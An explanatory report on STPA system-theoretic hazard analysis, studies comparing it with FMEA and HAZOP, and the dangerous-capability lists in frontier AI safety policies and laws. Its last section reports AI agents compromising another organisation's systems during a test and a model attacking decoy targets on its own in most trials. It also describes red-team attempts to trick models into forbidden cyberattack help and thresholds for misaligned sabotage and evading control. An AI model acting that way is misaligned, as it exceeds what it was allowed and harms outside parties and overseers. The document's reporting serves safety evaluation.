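In STAMP, a system is safe if its behaviour stays within certain constraints, such as "the doors stay closed while the train is moving". Accidents happen when the system's controls do not enforce such a constraint. The cause may be a broken part, which FMEA also covers, or it may be a bad requirement, a confused operator or a poor management decision. Leveson therefore defines risk by how well the controls can enforce the constraints, not by the probability and severity of failures.

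Leveson and Thomas use "controls" broadly, to include interlocks, backup parts, maintenance procedures, insurance, regulation and the courts. One of their examples is air traffic control. If every airline chose its own times and routes, too many aircraft might try to land at Heathrow at 5 p.m., even if every crew flew faultlessly. Keeping aircraft apart is a constraint on all of them together, so somebody has to be able to track and direct them all.

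Controllers enforce constraints through control loops. A *controller*, which can be a person or a machine, sends commands (*control actions*) to the process it controls and receives *feedback* about the results. It chooses its commands using a *process model*, its representation of the process's current state. This can be a person's mental model or as little as a few variables stored in a computer.

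The Mars Polar Lander's software stored a touchdown value as part of its process model. The value wrongly indicated that the lander was on the ground, where stopping the engines is correct. STPA analysts look for mismatches like this between the process model and reality.

*STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) borrows four conditions for control from the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby. A controller needs a goal, a way to affect the process, a way to find out what state the process is in, and a model of the process. The anti-theft device on the ferry had a goal, could affect the car, and correctly detected that the car was moving with its engine off. Its model was flawed because it didn't account for a car being carried by something else.

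### The control structure of the train doors

Thomas lists three losses for the train doors: somebody falls out of the train, a closing door hits somebody, and somebody cannot get out in an emergency. The hazards are that the doors close on a person in the doorway (H1), that they open while the train is moving or away from a platform (H2), and that people cannot get out in an emergency (H3).

The analyst then draws a *control structure*, a diagram of who or what controls what, with commands going down and feedback coming up. The doors are at the bottom, and the door controller is above them. The controller has four commands: open the doors, stop opening them, close them, and stop closing them. Sensors send feedback to the controller. A fuller diagram would have the driver above the door controller and the railway's managers above the driver.

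Even this small diagram shows a problem with the train from the FMEA example. H2 depends partly on whether the train is at a platform, and H3 on whether there is an emergency, but the motion and doorway sensors can detect neither. No programmer could make the controller safe without that information. An FMEA of the train's parts would miss this problem because it covers only failures of parts the train already has. Leveson and Thomas note that drawing the control structure is sometimes enough to make such gaps obvious. Suppose the designers now add a platform detector and an emergency alarm.

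### When opening the doors is unsafe

An *unsafe control action* is a command that leads to a hazard in some context because the controller gives it, withholds it, mistimes it, or applies it for too long or too short a time. The context is essential. If a command were dangerous in every context, engineers would not include it in the design. For "open the doors", Thomas finds the following:

| What the controller does | Hazardous if | Not hazardous if |
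|---|---|---|
| Withholds the command | People need to evacuate (H3), or the doors have closed on somebody (H1) | The train has made an ordinary stop and the doorway is clear |
| Gives the command | The train is moving or is not at a platform (H2) | The train has stopped at a platform |
| Gives it too early or too late | The train has not yet stopped or has started again (H2), or people are waiting to escape (H3) | The doors open a little late at an ordinary stop |
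| Ends it too soon | The doors open only partway in an emergency (H3) | The same happens at an ordinary stop |

In this analysis, keeping a train's doors shut when it stops at a station is not hazardous. Thomas points out that it would be if the railway counted inconvenience to passengers as a loss.

Leveson and Thomas call the four types "provably complete". This is plausible, because a controller either gives a command or does not, and a command can be wrong in itself, in its timing or in its duration. They treat a command of the wrong strength or direction as wrong in itself. But completeness only means that every unsafe control action belongs to one of the four types, and the analyst still has to find each action.

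Each entry can be restated as a requirement, such as "the controller must not give the open command while the train is moving". Analysts should record an entry even if a safeguard already exists, because the safeguard may fail. Analysts do not estimate probabilities. Leveson and Thomas rank results by the losses they could lead to, so a railway with a limited budget would need another source to tell which entries are likely to cause a loss.

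### Sixteen contexts and 32 cases

An analyst who fills in that table from memory can easily overlook a context. Thomas therefore proposes generating the contexts mechanically. He splits an unsafe control action into four parts: the controller, the command, whether the controller gives or withholds it, and the context. He then builds the contexts from the conditions named in the hazards.

For the doors, there are four yes-or-no conditions: whether the train is moving, whether it is aligned with a platform, whether somebody is in the doorway, and whether there is an emergency. These give 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 contexts. In each one, the analyst considers what happens if the controller gives or withholds the open command, which makes 32 cases.

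Thomas shortens his tables by merging contexts in which a condition makes no difference. Written out for all 16 contexts, his judgements are:

| Context | Number of contexts | Hazardous to open? | Hazardous not to open? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving, no emergency | 4 | Yes | No |
| Moving, emergency | 4 | Yes | No |
| Stopped, emergency | 4 | No | Yes |
| Stopped away from a platform, no emergency | 2 | Yes | No |
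| Stopped at a platform, no emergency, doorway clear | 1 | No | No |
| Stopped at a platform, no emergency, somebody in the doorway | 1 | No | Yes |

Opening the doors is hazardous in 10 contexts and keeping them closed is hazardous in 5, so 15 of the 32 cases are hazardous.

In the second row, a fire breaks out on a moving train. Passengers may fall out if the doors open and may be unable to escape if the doors stay closed. Thomas marks only opening the doors as hazardous because he assumes passengers can walk through to another car. Without that assumption, both choices are hazardous in all four contexts.

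He gives a formal test for such conflicts. Let P(c) mean that giving the command in context c leads to a hazard, and N(c) that withholding it does. A safe controller must withhold the command wherever P(c) is true and give it wherever N(c) is true. If both are true in the same context, no rule for the controller can be safe. Software can find these conflicts automatically, but engineers have to resolve them, and may have to change something other than the doors, such as by providing a way through to the next car.

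Thomas's tables seem to miss another conflict. Suppose the train has stopped short of the platform and the doors are closing on someone. The tables list opening the doors as hazardous in this case and keeping them closed as not hazardous. But H1 applies wherever the train is, and Thomas later derives a requirement that the doors must open if they are closing on a person and the train has stopped, without mentioning a platform. An analyst can fill in every cell and still get one wrong, though the layout makes the mistake easier for someone else to find.

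### STPA also enumerates

Thomas says that the generated list contains all the hazardous control actions and some harmless ones, so engineers only have to delete entries. The list is complete relative to the hazards, the controllers, each controller's commands, and the conditions with their possible values that the engineers supplied at the start.

Suppose the platform is on the left and the doors on the right open. The train has stopped, it is aligned with the platform, the doorway is clear and there is no emergency. The table classifies opening the doors as safe in this case, but passengers could step out onto the track. The analysis would miss this even if all 32 answers were correct, because none of the four conditions includes the side of the train.

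Adding the side as a fifth condition would solve the problem but double the number of cases for this one command to 64. For all four of the door controller's commands, four conditions give 128 cases and five give 256, not counting variations in timing. In his doctoral thesis, Thomas discusses ways to keep the tables manageable, including working at a more abstract level and simplifying them logically.

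STPA, like FMEA, is a method of enumeration. In FMEA, analysts list parts and the ways each can fail, while in STPA they list controllers, commands and contexts. The STPA list has the advantage that it can include behaviour that meets its specification, but both lists are complete only relative to the analysts' model of the system. Anyone who prefers STPA to a list of failure modes or dangerous capabilities therefore has to show that controllers, commands and contexts are better things to list.

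Leveson and Thomas recommend starting with no more than about seven to ten hazards, partly because people can check a short list for omissions more easily than a long one. They also tell analysts to go back and revise the list. If an engineer thinks of a dangerous command, such as opening the doors on the wrong side, that matches none of the hazards, a hazard is probably missing or badly worded.

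They also acknowledge that a control structure does not usually show purely physical relationships, such as how close two components are or how a fire might spread. On the train, for example, the diagram of commands and feedback will not show whether the cable to the door motor runs through the place where a fire is most likely to start.

### Two loss scenarios

In the last step, the analyst writes *loss scenarios*, which explain what could cause an unsafe control action, or cause a safe one to be carried out badly, and how either could lead to a loss. The two illustrative scenarios here adapt examples that Leveson and Thomas give for aircraft brakes.

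In one scenario, the controller's process model is wrong. The driver brakes hard on wet rails as the train enters a station, and the wheels lock and slide. The motion sensor measures how fast the wheels are turning, so it correctly reports zero. The process model then represents the train as stopped at a platform. The controller opens the doors while the train is still moving, and a passenger who was leaning on them falls out.

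In the earlier FMEA, the remedy for a faulty motion sensor was to add a second one, but if the wheels were sliding, two working sensors would both read zero. A sensor that measures speed over the ground would be more useful. A good FMEA team might also have thought of sliding wheels, but the team was looking for ways the sensor could fail, and the sensor doesn't fail when the wheels slide.

In the other scenario, the controller gives the right command but it isn't carried out. A stopped train is on fire and the controller commands the doors to open, but they stay closed. The motor may have seized, which the FMEA also listed. Or a crew member may have locked the doors earlier because they were sticking, and in that mode they don't respond to the controller. If the controller gets no feedback about the position of the doors, it may carry on as if they had opened. Leveson and Thomas describe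 this as a common flaw. A position sensor would detect the problem, and a manual release that works in every mode would let people out.

Analysts can include sabotage by considering how someone could cause the same scenario on purpose, for example by sending the controller a forged "stopped" signal. The rest of the procedure does not change.

Leveson and Thomas warn against listing causes on their own, such as "loss of power" or "sensor delay", instead of writing scenarios. They consider this the most common mistake at this stage. They say it hides how causes combine and essentially turns the analysis back into an FMEA.

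### Newer guidance on building scenarios

For a long time this last step was less systematic than the search for unsafe control actions, and some beginners got stuck on it. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, sets out a stricter procedure with four classes of scenario:

- The controller receives correct feedback but still acts unsafely.
- The feedback is wrong, late or missing.
- The controller acts safely, but the process receives something different from what the controller sent.
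- The process behaves unsafely whatever command it receives.

The sliding wheels illustrate bad feedback, and the locked doors illustrate a process that does not respond to its command. For each class, the analysts first write a broad scenario and look for broad remedies. They then fill in the details, considering causes with and without a failure, and look for remedies again.

The most useful part may be the method for finding how feedback can be misleading when no component has failed. The analysts assume that the sensor is working, work out what it must have detected to give the misleading signal, and ask what could have caused that. Thomas applies this to the Mars Polar Lander. If a working leg sensor signals touchdown while the lander is still in the air, the leg must have vibrated, so the analysts ask an expert what could make it vibrate during the descent. The answers include the legs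 swinging out and the parachute opening.

The same reasoning works for the toddler in the train doorway. Suppose the sensor reports a clear doorway when somebody is standing in it. If the sensor is working, the light beam must be unbroken, so the analyst asks how a person could stand in the doorway without breaking the beam. The analyst still has to think of a small child, but this question is much easier to answer than what might be wrong with the sensor.

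It is also easier to find the right question about the lander now that everyone knows the answer. Thomas lists 14 other applications, in fields including aviation, cars, nuclear power and software, and reports that in every one the new procedure found critical scenarios that people had overlooked. This is encouraging, but he is assessing his own method, and he does not report how many scenarios it missed. He also acknowledges that the procedure has more rules and takes longer to teach, and that it is unclear whether it takes longer to carry out.

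A reviewer can use the four classes to check whether the analysts have considered every part of the control loop, but the classes don't guarantee that the analysts have found every cause within each one. Thomas labels some of his examples "not a checklist", and in his introductory slides he describes a diagram of common causes as only a starting point that analysts need to adapt.

### People and organisations as controllers

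The same diagrams can include people. A train driver has a mental model, gives commands and receives feedback, and can make the same four types of mistake as the door controller. Leveson and Thomas want analysts to explain why an action might seem right to the person at the time, since designers can't act on "human error" alone. *Safety Analysis and Design Improvement*, a 2025 thesis, applies STPA to people and automation working together on the Tokaido Shinkansen, a Japanese high-speed line where there are plans to automate part of the driver's work. It looks for situations that are unsafe even though everything is behaving normally.

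A line from one controller down to another means only that the higher one has a way to send instructions, not that the lower one always obeys. Air traffic control is above pilots in the diagram because it has authority over them, but pilots can refuse an instruction, and sometimes should, to keep a flight safe. The analysis covers what happens if the pilots refuse an instruction or never hear it.

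Managers and regulators are higher up in the control structure. Managers send down procedures, training and staff and receive reports, while regulators send down rules and receive inspection results. Leveson relates this to ordinary management terms. A controller has responsibilities, its authority is the set of control actions it can take, and feedback helps hold it accountable.

Her main example is the 2014 explosion at Shell's Moerdijk chemical plant in the Netherlands, which she analysed with CAST, a method based on STAMP for investigating past accidents. While restarting the plant after maintenance, operators were warming the reactors with ethylbenzene, a liquid that reacted with the catalyst and produced gas. An automatic system closed the gas outlet to keep liquid out of the flare, but this also trapped the gas. The pressure rose faster than the relief devices could handle, and the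 reactor exploded, although every protective device had worked as designed until then.

The operators had increased the heat when it was already too high. According to Leveson, they thought the reactor was starting too slowly, and their instruments did not show how fast the temperature was rising. They also believed, as the plant's designers did, that ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst. Tests had once shown this, but the catalyst's composition had since changed and nobody had repeated the tests. Managers had let operators without the necessary experience write the restart instructions, and no safety expert had reviewed them. Government inspectors mostly checked that the company had the right documents.

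This explains much more than "the operators overheated the reactor" would. But Leveson had an accident report to work from, and she says she could only surmise some of the managers' reasons. It is less clear what an STPA team would have found before the explosion. The method would have prompted them to consider what might happen if the operators' process model was wrong, but the team might well have shared the belief that the reaction was impossible. Leveson's answer is to write down the assumptions a hazard analysis depends on and keep checking them. At Moerdijk, that would have meant watching for changes in the catalyst.

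Analysing an organisation also takes more judgement than analysing a door. The table of 32 cases is possible because the door controller has only a few commands and a few conditions that matter. A manager can give countless instructions, in situations too varied to list as yes-or-no conditions. The four types of unsafe control action still apply, but analysts have to choose which instructions and situations to examine, so their findings depend even more on how they model the organisation.

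## What comparative studies of the methods found

Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* claims that in every comparison with an older method, including fault trees, HAZOP and FMEA with a criticality analysis, STPA found all the causal scenarios that the older method found and many more, often ones that involved software or contained no failure. It also claims that STPA takes fewer resources. *Hazard Analysis of an Autonomous Container Handling System* (Heikkilä, Malm and colleagues, 2023) points out that the handbook gives no direct references for either claim.

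The *STPA Primer*, an introductory guide, mentions a theoretical argument for the first claim. Since STAMP covers component failures too, an analyst using STPA can in principle find everything that an FMEA would. Whether analysts do so in practice is an empirical question.

Early comparisons mostly favoured STPA. Ishimatsu and colleagues applied it to a Japanese cargo spacecraft and reported that it found every cause in the existing fault trees, plus others. Fleming and colleagues applied it to a procedure for changing altitude over oceans and found 19 safety requirements that neither official analysis included. Leveson co-authored both studies. Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017) note in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* that, until then, only people who had created or helped develop STPA had compared it with bottom-up methods.

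### What STPA missed

Sulaman and colleagues compared STPA and FMEA on a system that watches the road ahead of a car, warns the driver of a likely collision, and brakes if the driver does not respond. Sulaman had already analysed the system with STPA. Beer, who had 20 years of industry experience, then carried out an FMEA from the same documents without seeing Sulaman's results.

The FMEA produced 21 items and STPA produced 22. The study calls them all hazards, but under this report's definitions the FMEA items are failure modes and most of the STPA items are effects of unsafe control actions. Of the 30 distinct hazards the study counted, both methods found 13, only STPA found nine, and only FMEA found eight.

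In the table that matches the two lists, two STPA items each correspond to two FMEA items, so the 13 shared FMEA items match only 11 STPA items. That leaves 11 items that only STPA found, rather than nine. The percentages Sulaman and colleagues give for each kind of hazard fit 11 better.

The eight that only FMEA found contradict the claim that STPA always finds everything. One was a failure to switch from automatic to manual braking, and another was an attacker imitating a measuring device. STPA could have covered both, since the switch is a matter of control and Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to consider sabotage. A more thorough STPA might have included them, but the same argument applies to anything an FMEA analyst misses.

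The kinds of hazard differed less than Leveson's theory would suggest. An item could belong to more than one kind:

| Kind of hazard | Only STPA (11) | Only FMEA (8) | Both (11) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 8 | 5 | 8 |
| Component failure | 6 | 6 | 9 |
| Interaction between components | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Whole system | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Human error | 0 | 0 | 0 |

STPA found only two more interaction hazards than FMEA, which found three of the five. Sulaman and colleagues suggest that neither method found human errors because the system needs little human input. They saw a clearer advantage for STPA in the causes it gave for each hazard, which were more detailed and more often included late or missing signals. They concluded that the methods complemented each other.

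In *Application of STPA in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Koivisto (2025) examined a backup system at the Loviisa nuclear plant in Finland that adds water to the spent fuel pool if normal cooling stops. The plant's risk model already included an FMEA with 40 failure modes for 27 components, and four operator errors from a separate analysis. Using STPA, Koivisto found all 40 failure modes and scenarios similar to the four operator errors. Unlike Beer, he does not say he did this without seeing the existing model, and it is easier to find failures one already knows about.

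Heikkilä and colleagues compared STPA with HAZOP on a design for driverless vehicles that carry containers around a port, on roads they share with trucks, cyclists and pedestrians. Three researchers used STPA and two used HAZOP. The teams first agreed on a description of the system, and exchanged some ideas while doing so. The two teams found mostly similar scenarios, though the paper gives no counts. Heikkilä and colleagues attributed this to the similarity between HAZOP's prompts, such as "early" and "late", and STPA's four types of unsafe control action. But they thought HAZOP gave less help with designs that are dangerous even when they work as intended, because a HAZOP team looks for deviations from the design.

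### What the older methods missed

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, had 21 students at the University of Stuttgart use fault trees, FMEA and STPA. They randomly divided the students into three groups of seven, and each group analysed a train door controller, a car's anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision warning system. Each group used a different method on each system, and together the groups covered all nine combinations of method and system. For each task, the students had two hours of training in the method and then two hours to apply it, after which the group agreed on one list of software safety requirements.

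| Measure | Fault trees | FMEA | STPA | Statistically significant differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all reported requirements (mean) | 23% | 33% | 44% | Between all three methods |
| Share of all requirement types (mean) | 40% | 63% | 70% | No separate test reported |
| Minutes taken (mean) | 88 | 94 | 116 | STPA slower than both others |
| Applicability, rated 1 to 5 (median) | 4 | 3 | 4 | STPA above FMEA |
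| Understandability, rated 1 to 5 (median) | 4 | 4 | 4 | None |
| Ease of use, rated 1 to 5 (median) | 4 | 4 | 4 | None |

STPA and FMEA differed in the share of requirements (p = 0.021). If the methods were equally effective, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time. The abstract lists applicability among the measures that did not differ significantly, but in the detailed results, students rated STPA as more applicable than FMEA (p = 0.003).

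Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call the share of requirements "recall", although that term normally means the fraction of the right answers that somebody found. The three averages add up to exactly 100%, which is possible only if no two groups wrote the same requirement or if the total counted shared requirements more than once. The first is very unlikely, since all three groups analysed the same train doors. If the total counted duplicates, three methods that each found every possible requirement would have scored only 33% each. So the experiment shows that the groups using STPA wrote longer lists, but not whether those lists included what the FMEA groups had found.

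The result also rests on just nine lists, three for each method. The score for types of requirement avoids the problem with duplicates, but Abdulkhaleq and Wagner based the types partly on Leveson's own classification of control flaws, which may have favoured STPA. However, the groups using STPA took almost all of their two hours and might have found more with extra time.

Additional findings may also matter little in practice. In *Applying System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP) to Hazard Analysis*, Song (2012) used STPA to analyse part of the computerised shutdown system at the Darlington nuclear station in Canada. He compared the results for one function, which shuts the reactor down when its power is too high, with the original FMEA. STPA gave more hazards, failure modes and causes, and took more account of how the components and the operator interact. But Song judged none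 of the additions significant, since other safety analyses had already dealt with them. Engineers rarely analyse a nuclear plant with FMEA alone, so comparing STPA only with FMEA can exaggerate what STPA would add.

The strongest result for STPA comes from a fertilizer plant study by Jamal and colleagues, which Leveson describes as the most scientific comparison with HAZOP. Before the plant opened, an experienced HAZOP team examined its system for removing carbon dioxide and produced 436 actions. A hydrogen fire later broke out. The team had not identified that the valve supplying seal gas needed to close when the methanator, another unit in the plant, shut down.

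An STPA team then analysed the same system without knowing about the fire. The team could ask questions, but the answers could use only material from before the plant began operating. According to Leveson, the STPA results included the causes of the fire and the corrective actions that people at the plant identified afterwards. They also included unsafe logic in the automation, missing feedback, and conflicts between commands from people and machines, which the HAZOP team had not adequately considered.

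This is a better test than counting items, because the fire was a real event that neither team knew about. But the researchers chose a plant where HAZOP had already missed something, so HAZOP was certain to do badly on the most important item. Tests built around past accidents tend to include a method's misses and leave out its successes, because an accident that a team foresees and engineers prevent never happens. Leveson says that both methods found common physical problems, such as a blocked valve, but does not say whether the STPA team missed any of the problems behind the 436 actions. Thomas also appears to have co-written the study.

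### Time and cost

The evidence on how much time and staff the methods need is mixed. In Stuttgart, STPA took 22 minutes (about 23%) longer than FMEA, although the STPA groups reported about a third more requirements. Sulaman and colleagues estimated afterwards that their two analyses had taken about the same time, and Heikkilä and colleagues also report similar times. At the fertilizer plant, the STPA team was less than half the size of the HAZOP team and had less than half the time.

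Koivisto thought STPA offered little benefit at Loviisa for the time it added and was not worth using for the plant's probabilistic risk assessment. He thought FMEA was probably more effective for failures of single components. But he noted that the cooling system is simple and has almost no automation, so it was a limited test of STPA's strengths. He found the control diagram the most useful part of STPA because it combined information from many documents in a form that experts from different fields could discuss.

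Fleming and colleagues plausibly suggest that STPA might save time on larger systems. An FMEA team has to list even harmless failures, whereas an analyst using STPA can stop looking for detailed causes after finding a remedy that works. Being able to stop early helps less at an old plant like Loviisa, where engineers probably cannot fix every scenario. Koivisto found that STPA produced a great many scenarios there without ranking them.

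Heikkilä and colleagues found that participants need to understand the method much better in STPA than in HAZOP, where an experienced leader can guide newcomers. Leveson says that STPA has been cheaper in comparisons in other industries, particularly once people have training and experience, but that comparisons with HAZOP are still needed. An organisation might therefore pay more for its first few STPA projects and save money later.

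### Counting hazards without a complete list

Nobody has a complete list of the hazards in any of these systems, so the fraction each method found is unknown. Biologists have a similar problem when estimating how many fish are in a lake. They can catch some, mark and release them, and see how many of the next catch are marked.

The two lists for the car's braking system allow a rough estimate of the same kind. If one merges the FMEA items that correspond to a single STPA item, the FMEA list has 19 items and the STPA list has 22, with 11 on both. The STPA analyst therefore found 11 of the 19 items on the FMEA list, or 58%. If he also found 58% of all the hazards, the total would be

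19 × 22 / 11 = 38,

which is eight more than the 30 on the two lists together. This assumes that the analysts worked independently and that every hazard was equally easy to find. In practice both analysts probably noticed the obvious ones, so the number they missed is likely to be higher than eight.

Koivisto observes that the number of loss scenarios also varies greatly with how willing the analyst is to combine similar causes. For example, an analyst could write one scenario for all valves that stick shut or a separate one for each valve. A score of 22 against 21 is therefore almost no evidence that either method is better.

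A count also doesn't measure how serious the items are. Sulaman and colleagues classed 16 of the 22 STPA items as catastrophic and three as negligible, such as a missing warning when the automatic brakes would still stop the car. They put 15 of the 21 FMEA items in the top two categories, "catastrophic" and "critical". By this rough measure the lists were about equally serious, although the two analysts used different scales.

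### Differences between analysts

Some differences between the lists may come from the analysts who wrote them. For the car's braking system, one analyst used FMEA and another used STPA. Sulaman and colleagues accept that two analysts who start from the same information will probably produce different results, but think this had little or no effect on their study because both analysts were experienced. This can't be checked with only one analyst per method. A second analyst's STPA list might have differed from the first as much as the FMEA list did.

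Song thinks people using STPA may draw different control structures, and so find different hazards, because they understand the system differently. Heikkilä and colleagues found it very hard to judge whether a control structure is complete and at the right level of detail. The Stuttgart experiment controls better for differences between people because every group used every method, but its students had little experience of safety analysis.

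Leveson reasonably complains that in many published comparisons with HAZOP, the HAZOP teams are usually experts, while the STPA teams are often beginners who do the analysis badly, and the systems are often very simple. At the port, only one of the three people using STPA had used it before. But if supporters blame inexperience whenever the results are disappointing, their claims for STPA become very difficult to test. Many of the most favourable comparisons also come from people who developed STPA or teach it, and who may be more skilled with it and more inclined to see its advantages.

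A better study would have several experienced teams apply each method to the same complex system, then have independent experts match up the results without knowing which method produced them. Sulaman and colleagues suggest a similar study, with two or more teams of three or four analysts and a list of hazards from more experienced analysts as a benchmark.

Existing studies support a narrower claim than the handbook makes. Analysts who use STPA often find problems an FMEA or HAZOP has missed, particularly in automation and in how people and machines interact. They can also miss problems an FMEA finds, so engineers who already have a good FMEA should probably add STPA to it instead of replacing it. Whether STPA saves money seems to depend on the system and the team's experience.

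None of these studies covers a generally capable system. The self-driving port vehicles only move containers. In every case the analysts knew what the system was for, and most had a detailed description of its parts. A general-purpose AI model has no fixed purpose, so it is uncertain whether STPA would have the same advantages there.

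## Dangerous-capability lists in AI safety frameworks and law

Developers and lawmakers list the few AI capabilities that worry them most, because nobody can list everything a general-purpose model might do. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation organisation METR, covers twelve developers with published policies. One element these policies share is the *capability threshold*, a level of ability at which a model would pose a severe risk and its developer would need to add protections. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes such policies as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

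### What is on the lists

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds, two of them for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it could significantly help people with a basic technical education to make and use a known kind of weapon. It reaches the higher one if a well-funded team could develop a new kind by using the model in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there may be only a few hundred. The third threshold covers AI that could sabotage something important because it is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its developers did not intend. The fourth covers AI that can automate research in fields such as weapons, energy and AI itself, though for now Anthropic tests only for the ability to automate AI research. Anthropic still listed this version, 3.4, as current on 2 December 2026.

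The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) has three "Tracked Categories": biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. In each, a model is at the "High" level if it makes an existing route to severe harm significantly more dangerous, and at the "Critical" level if it creates a new one. OpenAI is also studying five "Research Categories", including a model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown. OpenAI promises a revision of the framework in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

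Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* in April 2026. The framework's main thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, among other areas. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter review, reports that the company has merged two other areas, misalignment and machine-learning research.

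The EU's Code of Practice lists risks instead of abilities. Companies that sign its *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) must always assess four: CBRN attacks or accidents, large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show another way that they comply with the AI Act.

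California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, includes its list in its definition of "catastrophic risk". The definition covers single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or, without meaningful human oversight, carrying out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Both California and the EU decide which models their rules cover partly by the amount of computation used in training.

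| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | EU Code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | No | Under study | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cyberattacks | No separate threshold | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, without human oversight |
| Manipulation | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Automated AI research | Yes | Yes | Yes | As a source of loss of control | No |
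| Misalignment or loss of control | Yes | Partly, under study | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All five documents include biological weapons, but only some include manipulation. In 2025, OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework it uses for its most serious decisions because the harms did not meet the framework's definition of severe. But the EU Code covers manipulation, so OpenAI (2026) includes it, along with loss of control, in a separate Frontier Governance Framework, where the company explains how it meets legal requirements.

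### From threat model to safeguards

GPT-6 Astra, the first model OpenAI has placed at the Critical level for cybersecurity, illustrates how a list entry works.

The entry begins with a *threat model*, an account of how the harm could happen. Someone who could find and exploit flaws in any software might break into military or industrial systems, or into OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) considers both a malicious user directing the model and the model taking unauthorised action by itself.

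Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and develop working exploits for them. It also reaches that level if, given only a broad goal, it can devise and carry out a new kind of cyberattack on a well-protected target.

OpenAI then runs automated tests, after deciding what score would suggest that a model has reached a threshold. It tests a version of the model that rarely refuses and has the best available tools, to find out what a determined attacker could get from it. Experts can then investigate further.

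Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that Astra might have seen the test material in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on this test than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and in the process discovered and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it found a way to run its own commands on a computer when a well-protected browser opened a file. It also gained full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user's account.

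The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, reviews the evidence and advises OpenAI's leadership, so test scores alone don't decide the outcome. The threshold refers to "many" critical systems, while OpenAI's public account of the expert tests describes one browser and one operating system. OpenAI probably had more evidence than it published, but it must also have relied on judgement about what else Astra could do. It seems to have erred on the side of caution.

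OpenAI's framework requires the company to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. In the summer of 2026, in an incident that did not involve Astra, OpenAI's agents compromised another organisation's systems while taking a cybersecurity test. OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks to make its infrastructure more secure. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra. It held back some larger training runs but continued smaller ones under stricter controls. It is debatable whether the smaller runs counted as "further development". OpenAI restarted a large run on 28 August, and its *Safety overview* (2026) announced Astra's release on 3 September.

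In OpenAI's safeguard tests, testers tried to trick the models into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Because some requests still got past Astra's refusals, OpenAI also uses classifiers that look for misuse and limits who can use the most advanced cyber functions. To find out whether the models might attack something on their own, OpenAI gave them extremely hard or impossible tasks with decoy targets nearby. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went after the decoys in 56% of tests, while Astra never did.

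### How a risk gets on a list

OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

- There is a plausible causal route to the harm.
- Tests can measure the capability.
- The harm is severe, meaning that it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars.
- The harm is new, in that nobody could bring it about in the same way, at the same scale or for the same cost with the tools of about 2021.
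- People would feel the harm immediately, or nobody could feasibly remedy it.

Some of these criteria can exclude a risk however serious it is. If nobody knows how to measure a capability, OpenAI may study it but will not track it. This is partly why nuclear weapons are only a Research Category, since much of the relevant knowledge is secret and OpenAI cannot fully study the risk outside a classified setting. The last criterion excludes harm that builds up slowly and could still be remedied. Under the EU Code, by contrast, the speed of a harm and the difficulty of reversing it count towards classifying a risk as "systemic", but neither is necessary.

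Companies that sign the Code must also look for risks beyond the four it names. For each model, they compile a list of possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. They should include possibilities such as major accidents and damage to public mental health. They must consider what they know about the model and similar ones, including past incidents, and then decide which risks are systemic. Under the AI Act, a systemic risk is roughly one that comes specifically from the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact in the EU and can spread widely.

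This is the broadest duty to search for risks in any of the five documents. It doesn't guarantee that anyone will find the important ones, since the company does the searching and decides which risks count as systemic. But the EU's AI Office can examine the result. *The EU’s General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a guide by the law firm BCLP, notes that before putting a model on the market, signatories must send the office a report on how they identified and analysed its risks.

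The companies' own policies give them more freedom. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. In it, Anthropic must explain how it chose the threats it assessed, which must include at least those in its policy. Google DeepMind (2025) describes "systematic risk identification" as part of its assessments. OpenAI reviews its Tracked Categories periodically or when it learns something significant. California's statute lists three routes to catastrophe, and the legislature would have to amend it to add a fourth.

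### Why developers and lawmakers use lists

The strongest argument for a list is that people can test a model against it before anyone gets hurt. An expert can check whether a model can break into a particular browser, but no one can test it for "catastrophe". OpenAI had some idea of Astra's abilities nearly four weeks before releasing the model and used that time to strengthen its protections.

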